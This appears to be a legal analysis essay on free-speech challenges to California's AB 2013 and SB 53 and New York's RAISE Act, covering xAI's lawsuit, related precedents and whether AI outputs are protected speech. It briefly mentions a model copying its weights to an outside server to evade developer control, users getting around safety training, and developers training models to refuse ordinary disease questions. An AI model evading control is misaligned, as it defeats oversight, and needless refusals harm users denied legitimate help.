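California enacted AB 2013 in September 2024. Anyone who offers Californians a generative AI system, free or paid, must post a "high-level summary" of the data used to develop it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints the twelve topics that a summary must cover. They fall into four groups:

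- Origin: the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they include copyrighted, trademarked or patented material.
- Contents: the number and types of data points, and whether they include personal information, aggregate consumer information or synthetic data.
- Dates: when the data were collected and when the developer first used them.
- Purpose: how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose, and whether and why the developer cleaned or modified them.

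According to *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026), the law applies to models released since January 1, 2022, and lets developers give the amount of training data as a range or estimate. It has no penalty clause, so the attorney general would probably enforce it through the state's unfair competition law. OpenAI and Anthropic posted fairly general summaries and did not sue.

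AB 2013 matters to the frontier laws because the challenge to it shows how courts treat an order to publish. It has no capability trigger and no threshold for compute or revenue, so it would cover models A, B and C once Californians could use them. The training-data summaries for A and B might still differ. If the developer had removed biology papers from B's training data, it would have to disclose the change and the reason for it, which would hint to readers what B can't do.

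### Judge Bernal's ruling

xAI sued on December 29, 2025, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. It asked for a preliminary injunction, for which it had to show that it would probably win. Besides its free-speech claim, it argued that the law took its trade secrets without compensation and was too vague. On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal district court in central California turned it down.

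As Sokhansanj and Arnold explain, Bernal started from Ninth Circuit precedent that applies strict scrutiny by default to orders to disclose information to the public. A more lenient test would apply only if the disclosures were commercial speech.

Bernal found that the disclosures were probably commercial speech. A training-data summary doesn't advertise anything, but the Ninth Circuit has also treated disclosures as commercial when they inform people about an actual or potential transaction. He gave the example of a customer who wants to know whether a developer trained its model on certain medical data, to judge whether the model is reliable enough.

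xAI had argued that California's real aim was to expose bias in training data and so influence the views that its models express. It relied on a passage about biased data in a legislative analysis. Bernal replied that the words came from the California Labor Federation, which supported the bill, and not from a legislator or the statute. He saw nothing in the law that would regulate or censor a model because of its data.

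That left the two tests for commercial speech, Zauderer and Central Hudson. Bernal was inclined to think the summaries met Zauderer's conditions because they were factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome. But he applied Central Hudson instead, because the Supreme Court has rarely used Zauderer except for misleading advertising.

Central Hudson lets a company argue that the state asked for more than it needed. For example, xAI could concede that customers care where data came from but still question whether it helps them to know when a developer first used each dataset.

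Bernal thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. He accepted that later evidence might show they were of little use, or that California could have achieved its goal by requiring less. He concluded that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, which wasn't enough for an injunction. He also rejected the vagueness claim at this stage, because the list of topics made the phrase "high-level summary" clear enough.

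### The appeal, and Sorrell's small part in it

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026. The judges appeared skeptical of the company's case and cited their court's recent decisions on drug prices and climate change, reports Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

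xAI wants strict scrutiny, while California wants the lenient Zauderer test. In its July brief, the state defended AB 2013 as advancing an important interest in transparency, according to Weld (2026), in *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. California could win and still come away with a precedent that hurts SB 53. As Transformer points out, even the intermediate test would give companies a firmer basis for lawsuits that delay disclosure laws.

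The main brief from California's allies makes little use of *Sorrell*. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed the brief with 28 scholars and civil-society groups, cites the case only for Justice Breyer's list of decisions that recognize privacy as a state interest. The group makes more use of a different *Sorrell*, a 2001 case in which the Second Circuit upheld a labeling requirement for products containing mercury.

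xAI's argument about bias nonetheless resembles the ink comparison in *Sorrell v. IMS Health*. A model needs training data in order to produce answers, and xAI says that California is targeting the data to change the answers. The resemblance is limited, because Vermont kept the prescription records from drug companies, whereas AB 2013 lets xAI train on whatever it likes. Vermont's legislature also put its complaints about drug marketing into the law itself, while xAI had to search a bill analysis.

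Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, which supports California, has given xAI a little more to quote by citing a Senate committee's statement that transparency "helps identify and mitigate biases". The group means technical bias, as when a traffic model trained only on weekday commutes gets weekends wrong. But xAI regards the choice of data as editorial judgment. A similar dispute could arise over SB 53 if its defenders described the law as a way to change what models tell people.

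### Four precedents

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that made licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them opposed to abortion, tell patients that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice was about the state's services, not the clinics' own, and because abortion is a controversial topic. xAI needs a broad reading of the second reason. California would cite the Court's statement that it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings or factual, uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

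Lower courts have since found controversy in scientific disputes as well as political ones. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that courts have struck down mandated cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate, because scientists disagreed about the danger. But in 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a local rule requiring shops to warn customers about radiation from cell phones carried in a pocket, although scientists disagreed about that too.

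The precedent most useful to a challenger is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). It concerned AB 587, a California law requiring social media companies to report twice a year to the attorney general. Companies had to state whether and how their terms of service defined hate speech or racism, extremism, disinformation, harassment, foreign political interference and drug distribution. They also had to report how many posts were flagged in each category and what they did about them. Penalties could reach $15,000 per violation per day.

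The trial court had upheld the reporting requirement under Zauderer, reasoning that companies only had to describe policies they already had and needn't adopt the state's categories. The Ninth Circuit reversed. It held that the requirement made companies recast their practices "in language prescribed by the State" and reveal opinions on contentious issues. Even a company that reported having no definition of hate speech would reveal such an opinion. Every covered company faced the same problem, so the court allowed a facial challenge. It applied strict scrutiny and found that these parts of the law would probably fail.

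California's best precedent is *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025), in which the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that requires drug manufacturers to report on their prices, including the factors behind a price increase. A state agency publishes the reports, except for trade secrets. In a passage that Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology quotes, the court treated product-specific economic information with "no independent expressive meaning" as commercial speech, even though the companies did not want to disclose it. An application to stay the decision was pending at the Supreme Court in July 2026, so the decision may not be final.

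*Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, decided on November 9, 2026, is the most useful of the four cases for predicting what would happen to SB 53, because the Ninth Circuit upheld some disclosure requirements and rejected others. The case concerned two California climate laws. SB 253 covers companies with over $1 billion in annual revenue, and SB 261 covers those with over $500 million, the same threshold as in SB 53.

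| Required disclosure | Commercial speech? | Preliminary result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emissions from a company's own operations and purchased energy (SB 253, Scopes 1 and 2) | Yes | Stays in force |
| Emissions from suppliers, customers and others it doesn't control (SB 253, Scope 3) | No | Probably unconstitutional |
| Climate-related financial risks to the company (SB 261) | No | Probably unconstitutional |

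Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for the majority, compared reports of a company's own emissions to product warnings for investors, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). She applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether the Zauderer standard would also have been appropriate. She credited studies showing that mandatory reporting of this kind cut emissions by about 7 to 8 percent.

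The financial-risk reports were different because they required companies to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, as Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains. Companies also had to judge how climate change should affect their plans. The majority saw these as subjective judgments on a politically contested topic, made within a framework set by the state.

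Judge Mark Bennett would have blocked all of SB 253. According to National Law Review, he believes emissions figures don't become commercial speech just because investors might find them useful. If a larger panel or the Supreme Court agreed with him, AB 2013 would also be at risk, because Bernal's ruling depends on customers finding the summaries useful.

### SB 53's public documents, item by item

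No court has applied these cases to SB 53, so what follows is a prediction. Some of the law's duties would probably survive a free-speech challenge much better than others.

The duty to publish a basic transparency report is the least exposed to a free-speech challenge. A release date, a list of languages and the types of output are facts about a product. "Intended uses" leaves slightly more room for judgment, and xAI has objected to similar words in AB 2013. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology replies that there is no controversy about what AI systems are meant to do. Restrictions on use are terms of a transaction, much like the terms of service that AB 587 required platforms to post. X Corp. didn't contest that requirement on appeal.

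The frontier AI framework contains both descriptions of a developer's practices and statements of its opinions. An account of how the developer protects its model weights from theft, for example, describes a practice. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit accepted that a company's existing policies might be commercial speech, but it objected to making companies explain themselves using the state's categories.

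The part of the framework on capability thresholds is more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge. A platform could comply with AB 587 by reporting that it had no definition of extremism, but a large frontier developer can't report that it has no threshold for catastrophic risk, because SB 53 requires it to describe the thresholds it uses. A company that considers talk of AI catastrophe exaggerated would still have to publish a document organized around the idea.

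California could answer that its definition of catastrophic risk relies on deaths, injuries and dollars. Unlike the meaning of hate speech, the harm of 50 deaths is not controversial. People do disagree about how likely AI is to cause those deaths, and a challenger would compare that to the dispute over glyphosate. But the glyphosate warning was about a cancer risk that the manufacturers disputed, while under SB 53 a developer reports its own assessment and may conclude that the risk is negligible.

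The summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments are the hardest to defend. Suppose the developer's report on Model A contained these three statements:

- In tests by an outside laboratory, the model answered 45 of 50 expert questions about pathogens correctly.
- The company concludes that the model can give expert-level help with making a biological weapon.
- The company considers it foreseeable that someone will use this help to kill more than 50 people.

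The first is a past measurement of the company's product, like a figure for last year's emissions from its factories. The second is a conclusion drawn from evidence, and *Stolfi* suggests that a court could accept it, since a drug company that explains a price increase also has to interpret its own records. The third is a forecast, like the ones SB 261 required. California could reduce its exposure by asking for test methods and results without asking for an overall judgment. The reports would then be less useful, because a score of 45 out of 50 means little to a reader who doesn't know how hard the questions were.

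SB 53's risk summaries have one clear advantage over SB 261's in a free-speech challenge, which is that they are closer to ordinary safety warnings. SB 53 makes companies assess what their own products could do to other people, while SB 261 made companies predict how changes in climate and politics would affect them.

But two features would help a challenger. First, the harm from A depends on what a user does with its answers, and the majority in the climate case rejected Scope 3 partly because it concerned third parties' conduct. Second, most of the likely victims aren't A's customers. A person choosing a chatbot to help with spreadsheets may not care whether it could help someone else make a weapon, so the summary is less clearly connected to a purchase than a side-effect warning on a medicine bottle is.

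Even if a court treated the summaries as commercial speech, California would have to show under Central Hudson that publishing them directly advances public safety. In the climate case, the state had studies of measured emissions. It can't produce similar studies of mass-casualty attacks that have never happened, so it would have to rely on intermediate evidence, such as developers adding safeguards after outsiders criticized their reports. It would also have trouble fitting SB 53 into the narrowest version of Zauderer, which is limited to deception, because the law's findings describe voluntary reporting as inconsistent and insufficient, not misleading.

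Under strict scrutiny, a court would ask whether California could have protected the public in a way that burdened speech less. In the climate case, the Ninth Circuit suggested that the state could encourage voluntary disclosure or regulate emissions directly. Direct regulation is a less convincing alternative for SB 53. A limit on emissions doesn't restrict what anyone says, but a ban on releasing A because of its answers about pathogens might restrict more speech than requiring the reports does.

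If a court struck down the requirement to publish risk summaries, the rest of the law might survive. In both the AB 587 and climate cases, the Ninth Circuit told the trial court to decide whether the valid parts could stand alone.

### Reports that stay confidential

Under SB 53, developers send incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use to a state agency in confidence. These filings seem safer from a free-speech challenge than duties to publish, even under xAI's own argument. xAI tried to distinguish *Stolfi* by arguing that Oregon's manufacturers reported to the government, while AB 2013 requires xAI to address the public. A company that reports an incident privately doesn't have to warn customers away from its own product.

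Neither *Stolfi* nor the AB 587 case is a good test of this idea, because in both states an official would have published the reports. But in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a requirement to write risk reports about children's online services, even though the state would have kept the reports confidential.

Keeping a report confidential can also weaken a state's argument for requiring it. A report that customers never see can't inform their purchases, so it is harder to defend as commercial speech. California would instead have to argue that its regulators need the information, which is a familiar reason for making companies file reports.

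If a court followed the climate ruling, incident reports would be easier to defend than quarterly summaries of risks from internal use. An incident report describes an event, such as the theft of a model's weights and the injuries that followed, while a quarterly summary requires predictions.

Confidentiality helps more with trade secrets. Sokhansanj notes that AB 2013 explicitly requires public disclosure, whereas SB 53 allows redactions, which reduces the risk that a company will claim the state has taken its property.

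### "They publish this anyway"

A defender of SB 53 would point out that the large developers choose their own thresholds and were publishing safety documents before the law required it. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology makes a similar argument about AB 2013. It cites documents describing models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and adds that xAI has "not yet shuttered its doors" since posting its AB 2013 summary.

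This is a good answer to a claim that the paperwork is too burdensome. It also shows that a company can describe these risks in its own words and add any context it likes. The group makes that point to distinguish AB 2013 from laws under which the government supplies a disputed warning.

The fact that developers write their own safety frameworks is a weaker answer to the objection about compelled opinions. Platforms also wrote their own content policies, and the trial court in the AB 587 case relied on that fact, but the Ninth Circuit reversed its decision. A company that publishes a safety framework by choice can also change what it covers or stop publishing it. SB 53 removes that choice and defines catastrophic risk.

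Not every such document is evidence of voluntary practice. xAI's frontier framework is dated December 30, 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect and one day after xAI sued over AB 2013. The thresholds that Google and OpenAI had adopted by July 2025 are better evidence, because SB 53 had not yet passed.

### Who might sue

Musk's companies are obvious candidates to bring a challenge, since X Corp. sued over AB 587 and xAI sued over AB 2013. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue, and xAI merged with SpaceX in early 2026, so xAI would struggle to argue that it falls below the $500 million threshold. Business associations could also sue. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies brought the climate case, and NetChoice regularly challenges state internet laws.

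A suit against the RAISE Act would go to the Second Circuit, where the Ninth Circuit's rulings aren't binding. New York might do better there. Besides the mercury-label case, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology cites *Volokh v. James* (2025), in which the Second Circuit held that a business can be required to give factual, uncontroversial information about the terms of its services. Requiring a forecast of catastrophic risk goes further than requiring information about terms of service.

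xAI has also sued Colorado's attorney general, in *xAI v. Weiser*, over a 2024 law meant to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending. The company filed the case in April 2026 and argued, among other things, that the law interfered with what its models say. Colorado replaced the law the following month, before it had taken effect, and no ruling on xAI's speech claims appears to be public. The case is therefore little help in predicting how a court would treat SB 53.

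In an executive order of December 11, 2025, President Trump told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws. He also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, including any that compel developers to disclose or report information in violation of the First Amendment. He asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. A president can't strike down a state law by executive order, and the order doesn't declare that SB 53 or any other disclosure law violates the First Amendment.

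The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026 and joined xAI's side in the Colorado case in April. But it argued that Colorado's law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, an argument with no obvious application to reports about biological weapons or cyberattacks. No Justice Department suit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act appears to be public as of early December 2026.

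## Which terms of a trigger depend on what a model can say

xAI's lawsuit is about what a company must publish in its own name. A company that wanted to attack a trigger itself would have to argue about what its model says, which takes more steps. To relabel a trigger as a rule about information, the company needs three premises:

1. The First Amendment protects a model's answers, or the weights that produce them.
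2. The trigger draws its line by what those answers convey.
3. The law burdens the developer because of where that line falls.

The state only has to defeat one of them. Winning that way wouldn't dispose of a compelled-speech claim, which concerns the developer's own words.

### Are a model's answers protected speech?

Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, are "inclined to say yes" to the question of whether the First Amendment protects what generative AI produces, and they give three possible grounds. One is the rights of the company that makes the model. The company picks the training sources and adjusts the answers with human feedback, much as a publisher hires reporters and sets rules for them. Volokh and his coauthors admit that this ground is uncertain, because nobody at the company has written or even seen most of the model's output. Another ground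 is the user's right to speak, since people use chatbots to draft their own work, as they use cameras to record what they later publish.

They consider the user's right to listen the strongest ground. Their best precedent is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). Federal law let the Post Office hold back communist propaganda mailed from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Supreme Court struck down the rule because it violated the addressee's rights, even though the sender was a foreign government. The argument is that if Americans have a right to read Chinese state propaganda without sending in a card, they also have a right to read a chatbot's answers.

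Barthold of TechFreedom, a think tank, also relies on *Lamont* but puts more weight on the company's rights. He sees a company's choice of training data and guardrails as editing, like a newspaper's choice of articles. He answers states that call a chatbot a product by arguing that a book is a product too. He thinks a state may regulate a chatbot's cybersecurity or energy use, as it may any other product's, but not the content of its answers.

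*AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (Salib 2024) argues that when a chatbot answers a question, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. The company isn't, because it set out to build a system that can produce nearly any statement. GPT-4 could describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, though OpenAI's engineers presumably had no message on the subject. Training a model to be polite doesn't make its answers the company's speech, any more than teaching a child to be kind makes the child's remarks the parent's. Nor can a corporation claim a speech right that none of the people in it has. The user isn't speaking either, just as someone who asks a friend for a haiku about pasta hasn't written the haiku.

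That leaves the model, which Salib compares to a foreigner abroad. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), the government refused a visa to a Belgian Marxist whom American professors wanted to hear. The Supreme Court held that he had no First Amendment rights and that a "legitimate and bona fide" reason was enough to override the professors' interest in listening. Other scholars attribute the result to Congress's special power over immigration. In response, Salib cites *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), in which the Court let California prisons refuse reporters face-to-face interviews with particular inmates. If a chatbot's answers are instead tools for making speech, he would apply intermediate scrutiny.

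Salib is persuasive about the company, but his account of listeners is harder to accept. His two main cases arose at the border and in a prison, where courts give the government unusual latitude. *Lamont* concerned ordinary mail to a man who wanted to read it, which is much more like using a chatbot.

In a dispute about Model A's answers on biological weapons, a developer might have to rely on listeners' rights anyway. Barthold lists help with illegal weapons among the outputs that companies choose to filter out, and a developer that tries to suppress such answers would have trouble calling them its own editorial message.

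In 2026, scholars still disagreed about whether AI outputs should be protected as speech. Aswad (2026), in *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers*, describes one camp that would protect outputs at least through users' rights, and another that would not. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) argues for protection and lists several skeptics, including Karl Manheim and Jeffrey Atik, who deny that outputs are speech. Salib thinks that denial goes too far, because a reader can get the same benefits from a chatbot's ideas as from a foreign professor's. *The Mutations of Machine Speech* (2026) describes a rival approach, drawn from consumer protection law, that treats the system as a product that can mislead people.

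Even if the First Amendment protected a model's answers, defamation law and other established exceptions would still apply, according to *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* (Volokh, 2024).

### What Garcia decided

The best-known ruling on the question is narrower than its reputation suggests. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued Character Technologies after her teenage son, who had been talking to a chatbot that imitated a *Game of Thrones* character, took his own life. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway denied the company's request to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds.

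The judge in the Character AI lawsuit wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output of the company's language models is speech, because the company had compared chatbots to other media without explaining why "words strung together by an LLM" count. Courthouse News overstated this, reporting that she had said the models "are not speech". Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, points out that her heading adds "at this stage", so she could have changed her mind later in the case. She also let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech", according to a report published by MTSU, a university in Tennessee. Her position on that point was close to that of Volokh and his coauthors.

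FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that a losing defendant can't automatically appeal such a ruling straight away. FIRE, a free-speech group, argued in its brief in the case that Conway had broken with a long tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media. The parties later settled, so the case produced no appellate decision on whether outputs are speech.

Conway's reasoning has spread a little, but not yet to frontier AI laws. She drew on Justice Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about social media. Barrett asked whether a human makes an expressive choice when a platform lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. Barthold lists two 2025 rulings that also used Barrett's concurrence, one from the Ninth Circuit and one from a North Carolina court, but both concerned social media. He objects that Barrett was only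 raising questions, and that courts have no good way to measure how much human choice is enough.

### Do the weights count?

A law might restrict a model's weights instead of its answers, for instance by forbidding the developer to publish them. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights. They rely on *Bernstein*, a 1990s dispute over whether a researcher needed a government license to publish an encryption program. The Ninth Circuit treated human-readable source code as expression but declined to say the same of object code, the version that instructs a machine. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the Python code that trains a model because engineers read and discuss it, which nobody does with a trillion individual parameters.

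*Bernstein* isn't binding precedent, so a challenger may not be able to rely on it to show that model weights are speech. Under *Sorrell*'s ink comparison, though, the challenger doesn't need to show this if a state bans the publication of a model's weights because of what the model would tell people.

A challenger therefore has a decent chance of establishing the first premise for text answers by relying on users' rights, though full protection is probably not assured. A state would be unwise to rest its whole defense on Salib's theory.

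### Swapping Model B for Model A

To test whether a term depends on what a model can say, we can apply it to Models A and B, which differ only in whether they can help with a biological weapon. If the term gives the same result for both, that difference in content doesn't trigger it.

| Term | Same result for A and B? |
| --- | --- |
| More than 10^26 operations in training | Yes |
| Developer revenue above $500 million | Yes |
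| General capabilities that match the leading models | Almost certainly |
| Distilled from a larger model, with "similar or equivalent capabilities" | Depends which capabilities someone compares |
| Expert-level help with a weapon | No |
| Unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime | Yes |
| Evading the control of a developer or user | Yes |

The test shows that compute depends on content about as little as a trigger can. If a developer used 3×10^26 operations to train a model that can write only poetry, the count would still be 3×10^26. The test doesn't detect a bad motive or a preference among speakers.

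A general capability term, like the EU's "high-impact capabilities", is slightly more exposed to challenge because somebody has to grade the model's answers. A challenger could argue that a law covering the most capable models covers the best-informed ones. But under *City of Austin*, an official may read speech to apply a rule, and "best-informed" doesn't describe a topic. The greater risk would arise if officials later decided that only certain knowledge counts toward capability.

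Under the distillation clause of New York's first text, coverage can depend on what a model can say only through the undefined phrase "similar or equivalent capabilities". If the developer distilled a copy of model A without the biology, an official could call the two models similar because of their scores on general tests, without singling out biology. But exempting the copy because it lacked the dangerous biology would make coverage depend on that content.

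### Size limits and the speaker problem

A challenger could make a different argument against revenue and compute thresholds, that they single out a few large speakers. The leading case for this argument is *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983). Minnesota taxed the paper and ink that publishers used, but exempted the first $100,000 worth each year. In 1974 only 11 publishers owed the tax, and one of them, the Star Tribune's owner, paid about two-thirds of the total. The Supreme Court struck the tax down.

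Barthold describes suppression as plainly the goal of that tax, but the Court found no sign of a censorial motive apart from the tax's structure. It held that the structure alone was enough to invalidate the tax. A challenger could therefore use the case against a compute or revenue threshold without finding evidence of a censorial motive in the legislative record.

Minnesota had also argued that large publishers could better afford to pay. The Court doubted that Minnesota meant it, because the state hadn't given similar relief to small businesses in general. California lawmakers gave a similar reason for putting SB 53's stricter duties on companies with more resources, but California has a better record of exempting smaller businesses. Its climate disclosure laws, for example, also apply only above a revenue threshold.

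The state's leading case is *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1994), about a federal law that made cable companies carry local broadcast stations. The companies objected that the law favored broadcasters over them. The Supreme Court called the law content-neutral and applied intermediate scrutiny, because Congress had acted on a special feature of cable, which is that an operator controls the wire into the home and can shut other channels out. The Court distinguished *Minneapolis Star* partly because the rules applied to almost all cable systems, not a select few.

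Frontier AI laws fall between the two cases. They cover only a handful of companies, like the Minnesota tax. But a state can argue that the covered models have a special feature, as Congress could with cable, because training compute roughly predicts how much damage a model might do. Revenue is a weaker predictor, since selling more subscriptions doesn't make a company more dangerous. The compute threshold is therefore easier to defend under *Turner* than the $500 million revenue threshold.

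The comparison with Minnesota's tax also has a limit that favors the state. The tax took money from newspapers for publishing, whereas a duty to secure weights or report an injury doesn't increase with the model's output, and a court might not see it as a burden on speech at all.

### Harm language, one behavior at a time

California and New York now share a definition of catastrophic risk that includes one clause about weapons and two about what a model does on its own. A court that treated these clauses alike would misjudge at least part of the definition.

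The weapons clause is hard to defend as content-neutral. Salib, who wants laws like this to survive, concedes that telling forbidden instructions for making a toxin from permitted instructions for making bubble bath requires looking at their content. He relies on *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), in which the Supreme Court upheld zoning limits on adult cinemas because the city aimed to prevent crime nearby, not to suppress the films. A state could likewise say that it objects to mass death and not to any idea about chemistry.

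That argument has two difficulties. First, under *Reed*, courts must look at a law's text before its justification, so Salib's reading depends on first establishing that outputs are only tools. Second, the harm in *Renton* came from a cinema's presence in the neighborhood, whereas A's danger comes from someone understanding its answer and using it. In *Forsyth County v. Nationalist Movement* (1992), the Court said that listeners' reactions to speech are not a content-neutral reason to regulate it. That case was about hostile crowds, and a terrorist following a recipe is a rather different kind of reaction, but the Court's reasoning is still a problem for the state.

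An AI model could help a customer make a weapon without explaining anything, by running a laboratory robot. Salib describes AI systems that control such robots, including one that can carry out a multistep chemical synthesis. "Expert-level assistance" covers both running the robot and explaining how to make the weapon, but only the explanation raises a serious speech problem.

The cyberattack clause is easier to defend, even though an attack consists of written code. Salib notes that officials have to read an output to tell whether it is an attempt to hack a power plant. But they would read it to find out what it does to a computer. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. The court accepted that code can be speech but treated the order as content-neutral because it targeted what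 the program did when run. New York is in the Second Circuit, so *Corley* would bind the federal trial courts there.

California and New York also limit their cyberattack clause to a model acting without meaningful human oversight, when there may be no listener. There may also be no listener when a model copies its weights to an outside server to evade its developer's control. It is hard to see how a law against such copying would infringe any right Americans have to receive information.

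### The exclusion for public information, from both sides

A state defending the weapons clause would cite the exclusion in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act for information that is already public. The exclusion reduces how much speech the law burdens, and it answers an obvious complaint that the state restricts a chatbot for quoting material it lets libraries provide.

*United States v. Progressive* (1979) is a loose precedent for the line between public facts and a new synthesis. A federal judge stopped a magazine from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer said he had worked it out from public sources, but the judge found that the article contained important concepts that were not in the public realm. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court reviewed the ruling. Under the AI laws' exclusion, publication elsewhere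 would likewise take the information out of the definition.

A challenger would argue that the same clause shows the law targets speech, because a legislature that cared only about what models do would not need an exception for information. The exception also makes the result depend on whether an answer is new, and free-speech law is supposed to encourage new knowledge. Because foundation models don't count as public sources, identical instructions could fall inside or outside the definition depending on whether another kind of source had published them.

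The exclusion's mention of information weakens the state's case less than it first appears to, because a definition that includes expert-level help with weapons already covers information. Deleting the exclusion would leave the clause just as dependent on content and make it broader. A legislature could keep most of the exclusion's benefit without mentioning information by excluding any harm that the model doesn't make materially more likely than other available tools do. That version would apply to downloadable attack code as well as to textbooks.

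### When harm language is a burden

Even a term that plainly depends on content may not burden the model's speech much. Under SB 53, what A can say about pathogens changes what a risk summary contains, and the objection to that is that it compels speech.

A challenger could still argue that the summary requirement is in effect a ban. Barthold makes this argument about a Utah law on chatbots that hold therapy-like conversations. He worries that its disclosure and safety-policy requirements may discourage companies from letting a model discuss feelings at all. Similarly, a developer that had to publish "this model can help make a biological weapon" might remove the biology from A, or never release it. The state would reply that embarrassment over an accurate statement isn't censorship. That seems right as long as the developer really is free to publish the summary and still release the model.

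The first version of New York's statute could have kept A off the market. Its release ban named no topic, so the state could have argued that the ban regulated risk. *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) makes that defense weak when the risk comes from a model's answer. The Supreme Court accepted that the law in that case could be described as aimed at conduct, but it applied stricter review because the challengers would break the law by communicating a message. That reasoning would apply to an order against A based on its answers about weapons, but not to one based on its tendency to break into hospital networks, even though both orders would rest on the same sentence of the statute.

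Timing also matters, because a rule that stops speech before it happens is a prior restraint. Mark and Scher distinguish two kinds, flat orders not to publish and licensing systems. Courts presume that a flat order is unconstitutional and allow it only against a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Mark and Scher think a licensing system for model releases would have a better chance in court, because its procedures would protect the applicant. New York's first text had no licensing procedure. The attorney general would have asked a court for an injunction against release, which is closer to a flat order.

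Barthold would add *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Supreme Court overturned a bookseller's conviction for having an obscene book in his shop because the ordinance didn't require proof that he knew what was in it. The Court feared that booksellers would stock only books they had inspected, and that the public would lose access to lawful books too. A developer can't inspect every answer its model might give, so to avoid a possible $10 million penalty, it might train the model to refuse ordinary questions about infectious disease. New York's test of unreasonable risk was less harsh than strict liability, but a cautious company might respond to both in the same way.

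### Would the weapons clause fall?

A court can treat a term as a speech rule and still uphold it. *Humanitarian Law Project* is the state's best evidence of that, but challengers can also cite it because the Court treated the law in that case as regulating speech.

Federal law forbids anyone to knowingly give "material support" to a designated foreign terrorist organization, which includes "expert advice or assistance". Several groups and individuals wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully and how to petition the United Nations. The government argued that the law regulated conduct and needed only intermediate scrutiny. Chief Justice Roberts disagreed, because whether the plaintiffs could speak to the PKK depended on what they said. The law prohibited advice drawn from specialized knowledge but allowed advice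 that conveyed only general knowledge.

SB 53 draws nearly the same line with "expert-level assistance" and its exclusion for public information. The Court called the federal version content-based, applied a stricter test than intermediate scrutiny, and upheld it 6–3.

In some ways the AI laws are easier to defend. The PKK's lessons were about peaceful advocacy, so the government had to argue that even this help would free up resources for violence and lend the group legitimacy. It wouldn't need that argument for a protocol for making a pathogen, because the link to harm is more direct. The Court also said that the government doesn't need hard proof when it is trying to prevent a harm that hasn't happened yet, and a legislature worried about the first AI-assisted biological attack would want to rely on that reasoning.

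It may not be able to. The Court deferred to Congress and the executive branch because the case concerned national security and foreign affairs, in which California and New York have no comparable role. The Court also stressed that the law applied only to speech directed to, or coordinated with, foreign groups that the speaker knew to be linked to terrorism. It declined to say that Congress could restrict independent speech that helped those groups, or ban the same support for domestic groups. Model A answers anyone who asks. Almost none of its users are terrorists, and the developer doesn't know which ones are.

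Congress has dealt with human teachers more narrowly. A 1999 statute makes it a crime to teach someone how to make a weapon of mass destruction, but only if the teacher intends the lesson to be used for a violent crime or knows that the particular student intends to use it that way. A challenger would cite this as proof that a narrower law is possible. The state would answer that a law requiring such knowledge would almost never apply to a chatbot, because no human at the company knows who is asking. Salib makes a similar point about *Brandenburg*, whose test requires intent and an imminent crime.

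Salib thinks a law limited to the deadliest outputs, such as instructions for making the nerve agent VX, might survive strict scrutiny. But he adds that users regularly find ways around a model's safety training, so a regulator may want a margin of safety, with consequences even for a model that explains how to make tear gas or rat poison. He expects that margin to make the law harder to defend as narrowly tailored. SB 53 and both versions of the RAISE Act are close to the narrow kind. They require mass casualties or enormous damage, so a rat poison recipe wouldn't normally qualify.

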